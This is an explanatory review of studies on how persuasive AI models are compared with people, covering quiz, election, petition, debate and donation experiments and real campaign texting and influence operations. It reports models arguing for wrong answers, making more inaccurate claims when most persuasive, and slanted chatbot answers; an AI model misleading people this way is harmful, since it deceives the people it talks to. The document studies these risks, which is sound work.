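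In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave participants a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question and paid them more for correct answers. During the quiz, a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders could earn money for success. (Earlier versions of this paper are usually cited under Philipp Schoenegger's name.)

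Quiz participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. Claude's lead was largest when it argued for wrong answers. Accuracy was 70% for people who took the quiz alone, 62% when a human tried to mislead participants, and 55% when Claude did.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and narrowed by roughly a point with each further question, mainly because participants became more resistant when Claude argued for wrong answers. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over the human persuaders, although it was better at deceiving people. That comparison is weaker because the humans had taken part in the earlier experiment.

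Hölbling and colleagues combined these two studies with five others, for a total of 17,422 participants. The average difference between models and people was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 28, that is about half a point, with a confidence interval from 1.3 points in favour of people to 2.6 points in favour of the models.

This average is a poor guide to today's models. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The results also varied far more than chance would explain, so AI may have a clear lead in some settings and humans in others, despite rough parity on average. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a broader analysis of 121 experiments, which likewise found no difference in effects on attitudes or behaviour, though AI was weaker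 at changing people's intentions.

The people in these comparisons were mostly ordinary survey participants who were motivated by payment but not trained in persuasion. Only later experiments, such as those in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared models with champion debaters.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025) studied what makes one AI more persuasive than another, and did not include human persuaders. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The average effect was 9.4 points.

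| Change | Added effect, in points | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | Rose with size when models had the same later training |
| Choosing replies with the trained judge (open models) | 2.3 | Fell by 2 points |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 | Fell by 13 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic instruction | 2.3 | Fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, compared with other instructions |

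The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and to differ only in the training after the first stage. A tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, so a developer would need about 160 times as much to gain the same 3.5 points from size alone. A small group without a giant model can also benefit from further training. A Llama model small enough for a laptop improved from about 6 points to 9 with the trained judge, matching the older GPT-4o.

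Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, and never more than one point with any method. Because the sample was so large, this is much stronger evidence than the debates with GPT-4 that personal details matter little. The results on conversation are less settled. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. The designs differed, and the second study was smaller, so it could easily have missed a gain of three points.

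The most worrying result is that the AI was less accurate when it was most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most effective settings would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. In these conditions, about 30% of the AI's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, models persuade by making many claims, and make more mistakes when they do.

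### Experiments during three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, 2,306 people talked to an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. The pro-Harris AI moved Trump supporters 3.9 points towards her on a 0–100 scale, and the pro-Trump AI moved Harris supporters 1.5 points towards him, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). A co-author quoted by Polskie Radio gives 2.3 points for the pro-Trump AI. The Canadian and Polish experiments had about 1,500 and 2,100 participants, according to Scientific American. In both countries, voters who opposed the AI's candidate moved by about 10 points.

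One likely reason for the smaller American effects is that nearly everyone already had a firm opinion of Trump. The same team's experiment on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, also produced a double-digit effect. Vargiu and Nai (2025), who note this result in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

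A fair comparison with advertising has to use votes as well. Talking to the pro-Harris AI raised the share of participants who said they would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and talking to the pro-Trump AI raised Trump's share by 1.4 points. These effects are still larger than those of advertising, but the gap is smaller than it appears from the shifts in preference.

The measured effect also depends on the comparison group. Lin and colleagues also compared the two AI groups with each other, and by that measure the pro-Harris AI raised her share by 3.1 points. This larger figure includes about one point that Harris lost among people who talked to the pro-Trump AI. The figures for Canada and Poland, 6 to 10 points of vote choice, also compare two AIs that argued for opposing candidates, so a campaign whose rival had no such AI should expect a smaller effect.

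In all three countries, the AIs that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every model to stick to facts. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. In the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one referee raised a concern like Tadepalli's about people who have already agreed to listen. The referee also objected that the researchers had not checked what participants did, such as whether they voted.

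### Changing minds and changing behaviour

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured behaviour. Models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

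The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave the organisation behind it about £0.08 more of their bonus payment. Signing and donating are real actions, but here they required little effort or money.

The researchers then tested whether the approaches that changed the most minds also produced the most signatures, and found no significant correlation in either experiment. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. The instruction to use facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction that combined all the strategies.

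With so few conditions, the true correlation could still be moderate. For the first experiment, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5. All eight strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes a correlation harder to detect. But another result also suggests that an AI can get supporters to act without changing their opinion much. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

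Most earlier comparisons of AI and human persuaders measured only attitudes, so they cannot show which is better at getting people to act. Someone who wants signatures or votes might choose the wrong persuader if they relied on a ranking based on opinion change.

### Persuasion in developers' safety rules

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomous models. The April 2025 version removed it, so a high persuasion score no longer triggers the framework's safeguards. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

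Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. OpenAI signed the code, so it has committed to assessing this risk even though its own framework no longer tracks it.

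DeepMind's threshold is difficult to test because it covers behaviour as well as beliefs. The petition experiments suggest that testing beliefs would be a poor substitute for testing behaviour, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve an experiment on high-stakes behaviour.

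## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026 and revised in November, is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. Kobi Hackenburg, who also led the study of 19 models and the petition experiments, ran four preregistered experiments with colleagues between October 2025 and May 2026. In total, 6,923 paid online participants took part in 18,978 conversations.

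Each persuadee exchanged typed messages with one persuader and was not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Persuadees gave three ratings from 0 to 100 before the conversation and again after it, and the average of the three was their attitude at that point. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group talked to an AI about something unrelated to politics. The fourth experiment measured donations to charity.

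The AI systems and the experts never argued with each other. They tried to persuade different people, and the researchers compared the results.

### The human persuaders and their preparation

The 295 human persuaders fell into five groups. The random laypeople came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The selected laypeople had won a four-round online persuasion tournament. The elite debaters had competed at world championships, and the coached elite debaters later received extra training. The professional canvassers were 19 people from a British fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations at work.

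The experts had good reason to try hard, since they could win bonuses of £1,000 and the canvassers also earned £140 an hour. The debaters chose their issues and researched them in advance, and the canvassers received theirs a week before they started. Because many persuaders held several conversations in a row, the researchers checked for fatigue, but found no decline in performance.

The AI side had far more evidence than the experts about what persuades people in this setting. Before the first experiment, each debater held about five practice conversations, lasting about an hour and a half in total, but received no feedback on how persuasive they had been. The selected laypeople knew only that they had advanced in the tournament. The AI models had instructions to provide a lot of information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier study with nearly 77,000 participants.

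### AI's lead over each group

The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though not every experiment used all of them. Across the first three experiments, AI moved persuadees by 12.9 points on average compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Effect against control, in points | AI's lead (12.9 minus the effect) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
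| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI's lead over the elite debaters is larger than the 3.6 points that separate the debaters from random laypeople. The tournament seems to have selected for skill, since its winners did 2.5 points better than random laypeople. But the debaters were only 1.1 points ahead of the tournament winners, so championship experience may help little in a typed conversation with one stranger. The canvassers, whose job is to persuade strangers, did slightly worse than the tournament winners.

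Another analysis puts AI's lead over the elite debaters at 6.0 points instead of 4.6. The 4.6 uses AI's average over all three experiments, while the 6.0 uses only the AI conversations from the debaters' own experiment. If the debaters' effect was about 8.3 points in both analyses, the AI in that experiment must have moved people by about 14.3 points. The 6.0 is the cleaner comparison because it covers participants who were randomly assigned to a debater or an AI within the same experiment. The 4.6 draws on more AI conversations and a wider range of models, but some of those conversations took place months later with other participants. AI's lead over the canvassers hardly depends on this choice. In the canvassers' own experiment, it was 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

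A few people could be much more persuasive than their group's average, so the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect. None of the estimates exceeded the AI's average. An unbiased estimate for someone exactly as good as the AI would still fall below that average half the time, so the researchers could easily have missed one such person. If there were ten such people, the chance of missing them all would be only about one in a thousand. The individual estimates are also rough, with a margin of error of roughly 4.5 points either way for each canvasser. This assumes the researchers reached their target of about 1,000 conversations per group, or about 53 per canvasser, and that ratings vary about as much as in the earlier examples. The result is strong evidence that people who can match the AI were rare in these groups, but it cannot show that there were none.

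People who left during a conversation could also have biased the comparison. Between 3.5% and 5% of the matched persuadees never gave a final rating, and in the first two experiments fewer dropped out of the AI conversations than the human ones. If bored persuadees quit on a human but stayed with the AI, the two groups would no longer contain the same kinds of people. To check for this bias, the researchers removed the most favourable results from the group with fewer dropouts until the rates were equal, then did the same with the least favourable. AI remained ahead even in the worst case.

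### Coached debaters and a slower AI

In the second experiment, the debaters used a coaching tool that gave them the feedback they had lacked. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. AI was still more persuasive than the coached debaters.

The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length. The debaters' messages in the first experiment set the targets, which were 51 words and 92 seconds per message. Delaying a reply is easy, but the models did not reliably follow instructions about length, so the researchers changed the requested length every day. If E is the debaters' average length, M the model's average so far and p the share of the planned conversations already completed, the next day's target is

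(E − pM)/(1 − p)

For example, a model that averages 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations gets a target of (51 − 24)/0.6 = 45 words for the rest, which brings its final average to 51 if it meets the target.

With these limits, AI only tied with the coached debaters. Persuadees rated the limited AI about 11.8 points lower than the unlimited AI on both the strength of its arguments and how much they learned from it, but only six or seven points lower on how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation. They rated it 7.5 points higher on how human it seemed. The limits therefore weakened the information the AI provided more than its manner.

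The tie suggests that AI's advantage came from writing more and faster, since its sentences were apparently no more persuasive than a trained debater's. But people who want to persuade others have no reason to limit how much or how fast an AI writes, so its advantage is no less useful.

The researchers acknowledge that the experiment's rules may also have slowed the human persuaders down. They disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-written text, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. This matters because speed and volume appear to be AI's main advantages. Real campaigners can paste prepared answers, and a canvasser with a good file of facts might have done better, although the file would not help with an unexpected question.

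### Claim density

Software counted the fact-checkable claims in each persuader's messages, such as how much the monarchy costs or how many people a benefit rule affects. Calling a policy unfair would not count. The unlimited AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the limited AI made about 12.

Across 13 human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The analysis uses the logarithm of that number, so going from 10 claims to 20 predicts the same gain as going from 20 to 40. Once the researchers adjusted for claim density, the remaining difference between humans and AI was 0.9 points, or 1.4 when they included the limited AI. Neither difference was statistically significant.

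This correlation is about 0.94 across 13 conditions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.98, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, it cannot establish that the claims themselves persuaded people, because a persuader who makes more claims usually also writes longer messages, replies faster, gives more examples and seems better informed. With so few conditions, these explanations are nearly impossible to separate. The correlation is also between group averages, so individuals who heard more claims did not necessarily change their minds more.

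The limited AI is better evidence in one way, because the researchers imposed the limits and assigned people at random, which shows that the limits caused the loss of persuasiveness. But the limits cut length and speed as well as claims, so the experiment does not show which of these mattered. Other experiments changed the use of facts more directly. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in the election studies of 2025, chatbots instructed not to use facts were far less persuasive. Together, these results make it likely that information is an important cause of the effect, though it may explain less of AI's lead than the 89% might suggest.

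Counting only the accurate claims gave a weaker fit, possibly because persuadees could not tell them from the inaccurate ones and were persuaded by both. Mistakes by the automated fact-checker could also explain it, since they would weaken any correlation with accuracy. Outsiders cannot use the conversations to determine which explanation is right, because the UK AI Security Institute does not allow most transcripts to be shared. The researchers published 24 examples, along with the claim counts and other measures.

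Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, thinks it is good news that facts matter in persuasion. In a commentary quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), he argues that if persuasion requires evidence, reality limits what anyone can be persuaded of. His argument is strongest when the claims are true, but in these experiments some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate. True facts can also mislead if the persuader leaves out everything on the other side, and these persuaders had a position to defend.

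### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. After each conversation, the person being persuaded received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity.

In the paper's first version, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4p more on average than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 17.2p more. The difference between the AI and canvassers was 10.8p (95% confidence interval 6.4p to 15.1p). The AI persuaded more people to give something, by six percentage points, and those who gave also gave more.

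The ratio of AI's effect to the canvassers' is nearly three in the June version and more than three in the abstract of the revision. The difference in pence is a much better summary than these ratios because the canvassers' own effect is so uncertain, with a confidence interval from zero to 12.8p. With a true effect of 17.2p, AI would be about 1.3 times as effective as the canvassers if their true effect were 12.8p, and nearly nine times as effective if it were 2p.

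The researchers instructed the AI to describe what a donation would achieve, such as helping a particular number of children. They chose this strategy because it had changed behaviour, while plain facts had worked badly in the petition experiments. Persuadees rated the AI above the canvassers on this approach and on six others it had no instructions to use, such as making a concrete plan to give. Those ratings may partly reflect a general good impression, since someone who liked the conversation or had just donated might rate the persuader highly on everything.

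This experiment is a more demanding test than asking for an opinion, and the canvassers were raising money for a cause they knew well. But Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the researchers overstate the result, because donations of fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about ordinary giving. AppcoUK's team had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Those donors gave their own money, whereas the persuadees were deciding what to do with a bonus they had just received. The canvassers also normally work in person, which they could not do here.

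### What remained after five to ten months

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the persuadees to a follow-up survey. The median time since the conversation was ten months for the first two experiments and about five months for the others. AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 15% of the original. The human persuaders' effects had also shrunk substantially.

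If the elite debaters' effect shrank by the same proportion as the AI's, the AI's lead over them would now be only about 0.7 points. Only a very large survey could detect a difference that small. The AI's lead in the immediate results therefore does not show that it is better at changing minds permanently.

Most of the decay may happen early. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. At that rate, only about 1% would remain after five months, but the other study found 15%, which suggests that the decline slows. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

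The persuadees in the charity experiment received another £1 and the same choice about donating it. After four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. The follow-up was not preregistered, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who ignore it. Repeated conversations might preserve or increase the effect, but these experiments did not test that. A short-lived effect can still influence a decision made soon afterwards, such as a donation or a vote the next day.

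### Formal debates

Before language models, the best-known contest between an AI and a champion debater was a public debate in San Francisco on 11 February 2019. IBM's Project Debater argued that governments should subsidise preschool, and Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, argued against it. Both sides learned the topic 15 minutes in advance, according to VentureBeat (2019). Slides from IBM Research (2019) show that each side had four minutes for an opening speech, four for a rebuttal and two for a summary. Project Debater drew its arguments from 400 million published articles.

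Fortune (2019) reported that the audience judged Natarajan the narrow winner. Noam Slonim, who led the project, told the audience that the system's rhetorical skills were not yet at Natarajan's level, according to Government Technology. But in a poll after the debate, more than half of the audience said Project Debater had enriched their knowledge, compared with about 20% for Natarajan, according to VentureBeat. Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* reports that the system had won one debate and almost tied another the year before, in 2018.

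The audience apparently learned more from the machine but still preferred the human. Equal speaking time may be part of the reason, because it prevents an AI from saying more than its opponent. The limited AI in the 2026 experiments was under a similar restriction when it tied with the coached debaters. One debate before one audience can't confirm this explanation, and Project Debater was also much weaker than today's models.

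Language models soon matched experienced debaters. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) describes a system in which several agents prepared arguments together. The system took part in 30 debates against a group of ten human debaters, and its best versions matched or outranked the humans in rankings based on human judging.

Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *This House Debates AI*, in which Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, faced 20 experienced debaters in 100 written debates. Each debate had six turns, and five people rated the anonymous transcript. The model won 51.2% of the time, which would be 256 of the 500 individual verdicts. The margin of error is about 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on how often raters of the same debate agreed, so the result is compatible with parity or a small lead for either side.

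Llama ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. The ranking is imprecise because each person took part in only about five debates, but it suggests that the best of these debaters were better than Llama. The model did well mostly on presentation, such as clarity and confidence. It matched the humans on most measures of substance, including evidence and originality. A 2026 model would probably do better, though nobody has repeated this test with one.

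Some stronger claims about debating systems rest on much weaker evidence. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system won 85% of 20 simulated rounds of American policy debate. Another AI judged the rounds, and the system faced opening cases that people had written in advance, with no human opponent to answer its speeches. Five experienced coaches also preferred its arguments to human ones, but they compared only three of each. The results support the claim that the system can write good debate material, but they don't show that it is unusually good at changing people's minds.

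Debates also measure something different from persuasion experiments. Debate judges hear both sides and decide who argued better, which they can do without changing their own view. In the 2026 experiments, the persuadee heard one side and was the only opponent. The two measures are related, since raters in *This House Debates AI* tended to shift towards the side they named the winner. But a stream of claims from one side may be much more persuasive to someone who has done no research than to someone who also hears a prepared opponent. A direct test would have a current AI debate a champion debater and measure the audience's opinions before and after.

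### People and settings outside the experiments

None of the persuaders spoke, and a voice or a face might help human persuaders more than AI, because people can show warmth and react to a listener's hesitation. Earlier experiments suggest the gain may be modest. Political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than text, and adding careful, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations did not increase persuasion. None of these experiments compared a skilled canvasser on a doorstep with an AI, which would also need a convincing voice to compete in spoken conversation.

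The persuaders and the people they tried to persuade were strangers. Much political persuasion happens between people who already know each other, or between voters and a leader they have followed for years. The researchers accept that AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against persuaders whom their audience knows and trusts. An AI that talks to the same person every day might also gain trust over time, but a single 14-minute conversation is little evidence of that.

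The people being persuaded had also agreed to take part and were paid about £12 an hour. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, shares Tadepalli's concern about this in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) and thinks attention is harder to win than agreement. A long message full of facts may even be a disadvantage with people who are not paid and have not agreed to listen, since they can ignore it. Finding out whether AI can reach voters outside a study will require evidence from real campaigns.

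The people being persuaded did not know whether they were talking to an AI. Some might resist if they knew, but there is little evidence for this so far. The researchers cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, although it tested messages, not long conversations.

The experts also did not include any successful politicians or diplomats. World championship debaters are clearly among the best at competitive debate, and the canvassers were experienced professionals, but Linch's examples of peak human ability are Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussions and Henry Kissinger in diplomacy. A negotiator also has to make concessions, whereas the persuaders in these experiments only had to defend a fixed position.

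Linch concludes that AI's persuasive ability is between that of a median person and a median professional, if persuasion includes building relationships and influencing large groups. This is partly an impression based on how little AI seems to have influenced people outside experiments, which could also be due to its limited access to audiences. The conclusion is compatible with the strong evidence that AI beats skilled human persuaders in short typed conversations with willing strangers, because those experiments test a much narrower skill.

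## Persuasion in real campaigns

The people being persuaded in the experiments were paid volunteers. But a campaign has to reach voters, get them to reply and hold their attention before it can change their minds, and the change has to last until they vote.

Losses along this chain multiply. Suppose that a share c of the people a campaign contacts have a conversation with its AI, that each conversation moves a person by d points, and that a share r of the effect remains on election day. The average shift over everyone contacted is

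shift = c × d × r

In the 2026 experiments against debaters and canvassers, c was close to 1, because at least 95% of persuadees stayed to the end. In a campaign, c can be close to zero. Early in 2024, Matthew Diemer, a candidate for Congress in Ohio, tried an AI telephone caller that made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes. Nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing the voice call itself an AI volunteer, according to DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t*, so the calls could not test how persuasive the system was.

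### AI text conversations before the 2026 midterms

By the US midterm elections of November 2026, some campaigns were using language models to text with voters. According to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), a person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI answers anyone who replies. Convos, one of the firms selling the service, says its bots reply within 30 seconds in any language. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) explains that the AI agents work from material the campaign has approved, and that some only record what voters care about, while others also try to change their minds.

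The known customers include Ace Parsi, a Democrat in heavily Republican West Virginia who told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI". Hindustan Times reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, paid the texting company Daisychain $170,000. It is hard to establish how many campaigns are customers because many don't want publicity. Other campaigns avoided using a chatbot to speak for the candidate because it might say something false or offensive.

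The best figures on reach come from Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting and so has an incentive to report large numbers. It told CBS News in October that it had sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per 100 texts.

Other reply rates look inconsistent with this. In July, a partner at the firm told KERA News that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. By then the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, a rate of about 1%. The figures would be consistent if the firm counts only the longer exchanges as conversations, since its percentages imply 125,000 to 250,000 replies and 12,500 to 50,000 long exchanges. But Tadepalli cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters responded, so the firm's 5% to 10% may be far from typical.

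These campaigns also competed with many other messages. Americans received about 15 billion political texts in 2022, or 50 for every phone, according to an estimate in Washingtonian's *Why Are Annoying Political Texts Out of Control?* (2024). Vector Political's 3 million would be 0.02% of that. Jessica Alter, whose organisation Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, told KERA News that texting worked until campaigns overused it. She doubts that AI can make it work again when people already hate it.

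### How far 35,000 conversations could move opinion

In the experiments against debaters and canvassers, AI moved persuadees by 12.9 points on average. If each of Vector Political's conversations did the same, the average shift over everyone the firm texted would be

(35,000 / 3,000,000) × 12.9 ≈ 0.15 points

on a scale from 0 to 100. This assumes that each text went to a different person, that every conversation aimed to persuade and was as effective as one in the experiments, and that people who didn't have a conversation didn't change their views. It also ignores decay. In the US election experiment of 2024, about a third of the effect remained after a month, according to AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). The table shows how the result depends on these assumptions, changing one at a time.

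| Assumption | Average shift over everyone texted, in points |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions above | 0.15 |
| Each person received three texts, so the firm reached 1 million people | 0.45 |
| A third of the effect remains on election day | 0.05 |
| Only one conversation in five had any effect | 0.03 |

Changing someone's attitude also doesn't always change their vote. In the US experiment, talking to the pro-Harris AI raised the share of people intending to vote for her by 2.1 percentage points. At that rate, 35,000 conversations would gain about 735 votes. Those votes could decide a close state legislative race if they were all in one district, but would make no noticeable difference if spread across all the firm's clients.

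The people who reply to a political text may also differ from the paid participants in the experiments. If they are mostly supporters, the AI has few minds to change, though it might still persuade some of them to vote. If they are mostly opponents who want an argument, they may be harder to persuade than those participants.

### Tadepalli's argument

Tadepalli reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible somewhere. He looks for them in the midterms and in foreign influence operations, and concludes that the persuasive effects found in studies have not carried over to the real world.

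Tadepalli's evidence on campaign chatbots is consistent with the reach calculation. Few voters talked to the chatbots, so the evidence doesn't show how persuasive the chatbots were with those who did. But Tadepalli also gives reasons to think that chatbots are less persuasive outside studies. He argues that study participants trust the AI by default, and that people who are willing to take part probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The second reason is less convincing for the American election experiment, where the AI moved committed Trump supporters, although only by 3.9 points.

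### AI-made advertisements

Tadepalli also cites advertising from the midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimates that campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, over 90% of it in support of Republicans. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports for NPR that many of those Republicans lost. One Republican advertisement showed El-Sayed and other left-wing politicians plotting inside a Trojan horse. James Talarico, a Democrat who was among the most frequent targets of deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio), won the Senate race in Texas.

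These advertisements are poor evidence about the ability that the experiments tested, because viewers could not question the AI that produced the pictures or raise objections to it. They mainly test whether cheap synthetic video works. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, told NPR that the AI advertisements often became absurd, whereas successful advertisements tend to show real people telling true stories. One voter in Texas remembered thinking that an AI advertisement was obviously fake, but could recall nothing else about it.

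The Republican defeats don't show that the advertisements failed, either. A candidate who would have lost by six points without them might have lost by five with them. Ordinary advertising shifts vote choice by less than one point, so AI advertisements that worked equally well could not have saved most candidates in a bad year for their party. Campaigns that are behind may also be more willing to try something new, which would make the method look worse than it is. The strategists' doubts are informed opinions, but measuring the effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see the advertisements.

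### Election results and polls

Tadepalli considers the polls his most compelling evidence. He argues that if AI messages had won over voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, because they did most of the AI advertising. But he cites a Washington Post report that the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This comparison can detect only a large effect that came very late. If an AI persuaded a voter in September, polls taken in October would already have included that voter's new choice. Polls can also be wrong for other reasons, such as a mistaken guess about who will vote, and an error of four points could hide an AI effect of one point in either direction. Even if sampling were the only source of error, a poll would need about 38,000 respondents to bring the margin of error for a candidate's share down to half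 a point.

The argument also assumes that AI mainly helped Republicans. That is true of advertising, and experts told KERA News that Republicans were adopting AI faster in general, but Parsi and El-Sayed are Democrats. Democrats beat their polls by four points, but there is no good reason to credit campaign chatbots for this gap, and it is similarly weak evidence that AI persuasion failed. The results do make it unlikely that AI gave Republicans a late gain of several points, since something even larger would have had to cancel it.

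### Covert influence operations

Foreign governments have strong motives to persuade and few scruples about their methods. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations that used ChatGPT, from countries including Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far such material spreads among real audiences. Many of them had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

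Again, this is mainly a failure to win attention. The scale measures spread, not whether the few real readers changed their minds. The first report also describes older models that mostly wrote posts and comments, while the strongest experimental results come from newer models in long conversations. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches on its own products, so its reports would miss one that used an open model and passed for ordinary public opinion, although an operation that swayed millions of people would be hard to hide completely.

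More recent operations show no clear sign of success. Hindustan Times reports that a Russian network was probably behind videos in which a supposed former student falsely accused Talarico of sex crimes. He won, but we can't tell from the result how many votes he lost because of the videos. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chip maker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind, which is plausible, but he gives no data.

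### Simon's account of the bottlenecks

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part of influence. Getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, including its good uses, such as talking people out of conspiracy theories or helping them quit smoking.

He also compares an experimental shift of about ten points to someone who is mildly against beer, talks to the barman and leaves lukewarm about it, but still prefers white wine. Many people whose views an AI shifts would likewise vote as they had planned. The shift matters most for people who were nearly undecided.

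Simon's point about existing views fits the election experiments, in which AI moved people much further on an unfamiliar Massachusetts ballot proposal than on Trump and Harris. But it also suggests that voters are less protected from persuasion when they have no view yet. Many Americans vote in local races where they have never heard of the candidates, and a single conversation could provide most of what they know. Most people wouldn't bother to talk to a campaign, but they might ask a chatbot they already use.

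### Lower costs and chatbots that voters consult themselves

If AI makes persuasion much cheaper, campaigns can make up for a low reply rate by contacting more people. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is fairly modest, even though running a chatbot costs very little, because these figures include the cost of reaching people, which a cheaper model would not reduce. At $48 to $75 each, El-Sayed's $170,000 would pay to persuade roughly 2,300 to 3,500 voters, enough to matter only in a very close statewide race.

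A campaign doesn't have to win a voter's attention when the voter starts the conversation. Hindustan Times reports that, according to the American Association of Political Consultants, at least 38% of voters had gotten information about the election from AI summaries in search results. If slanted answers moved each of those voters by only 0.4 points, the average over all voters would be 0.15 points. That equals the first estimate for the texting campaign, but over the whole electorate rather than only the people on a texting list.

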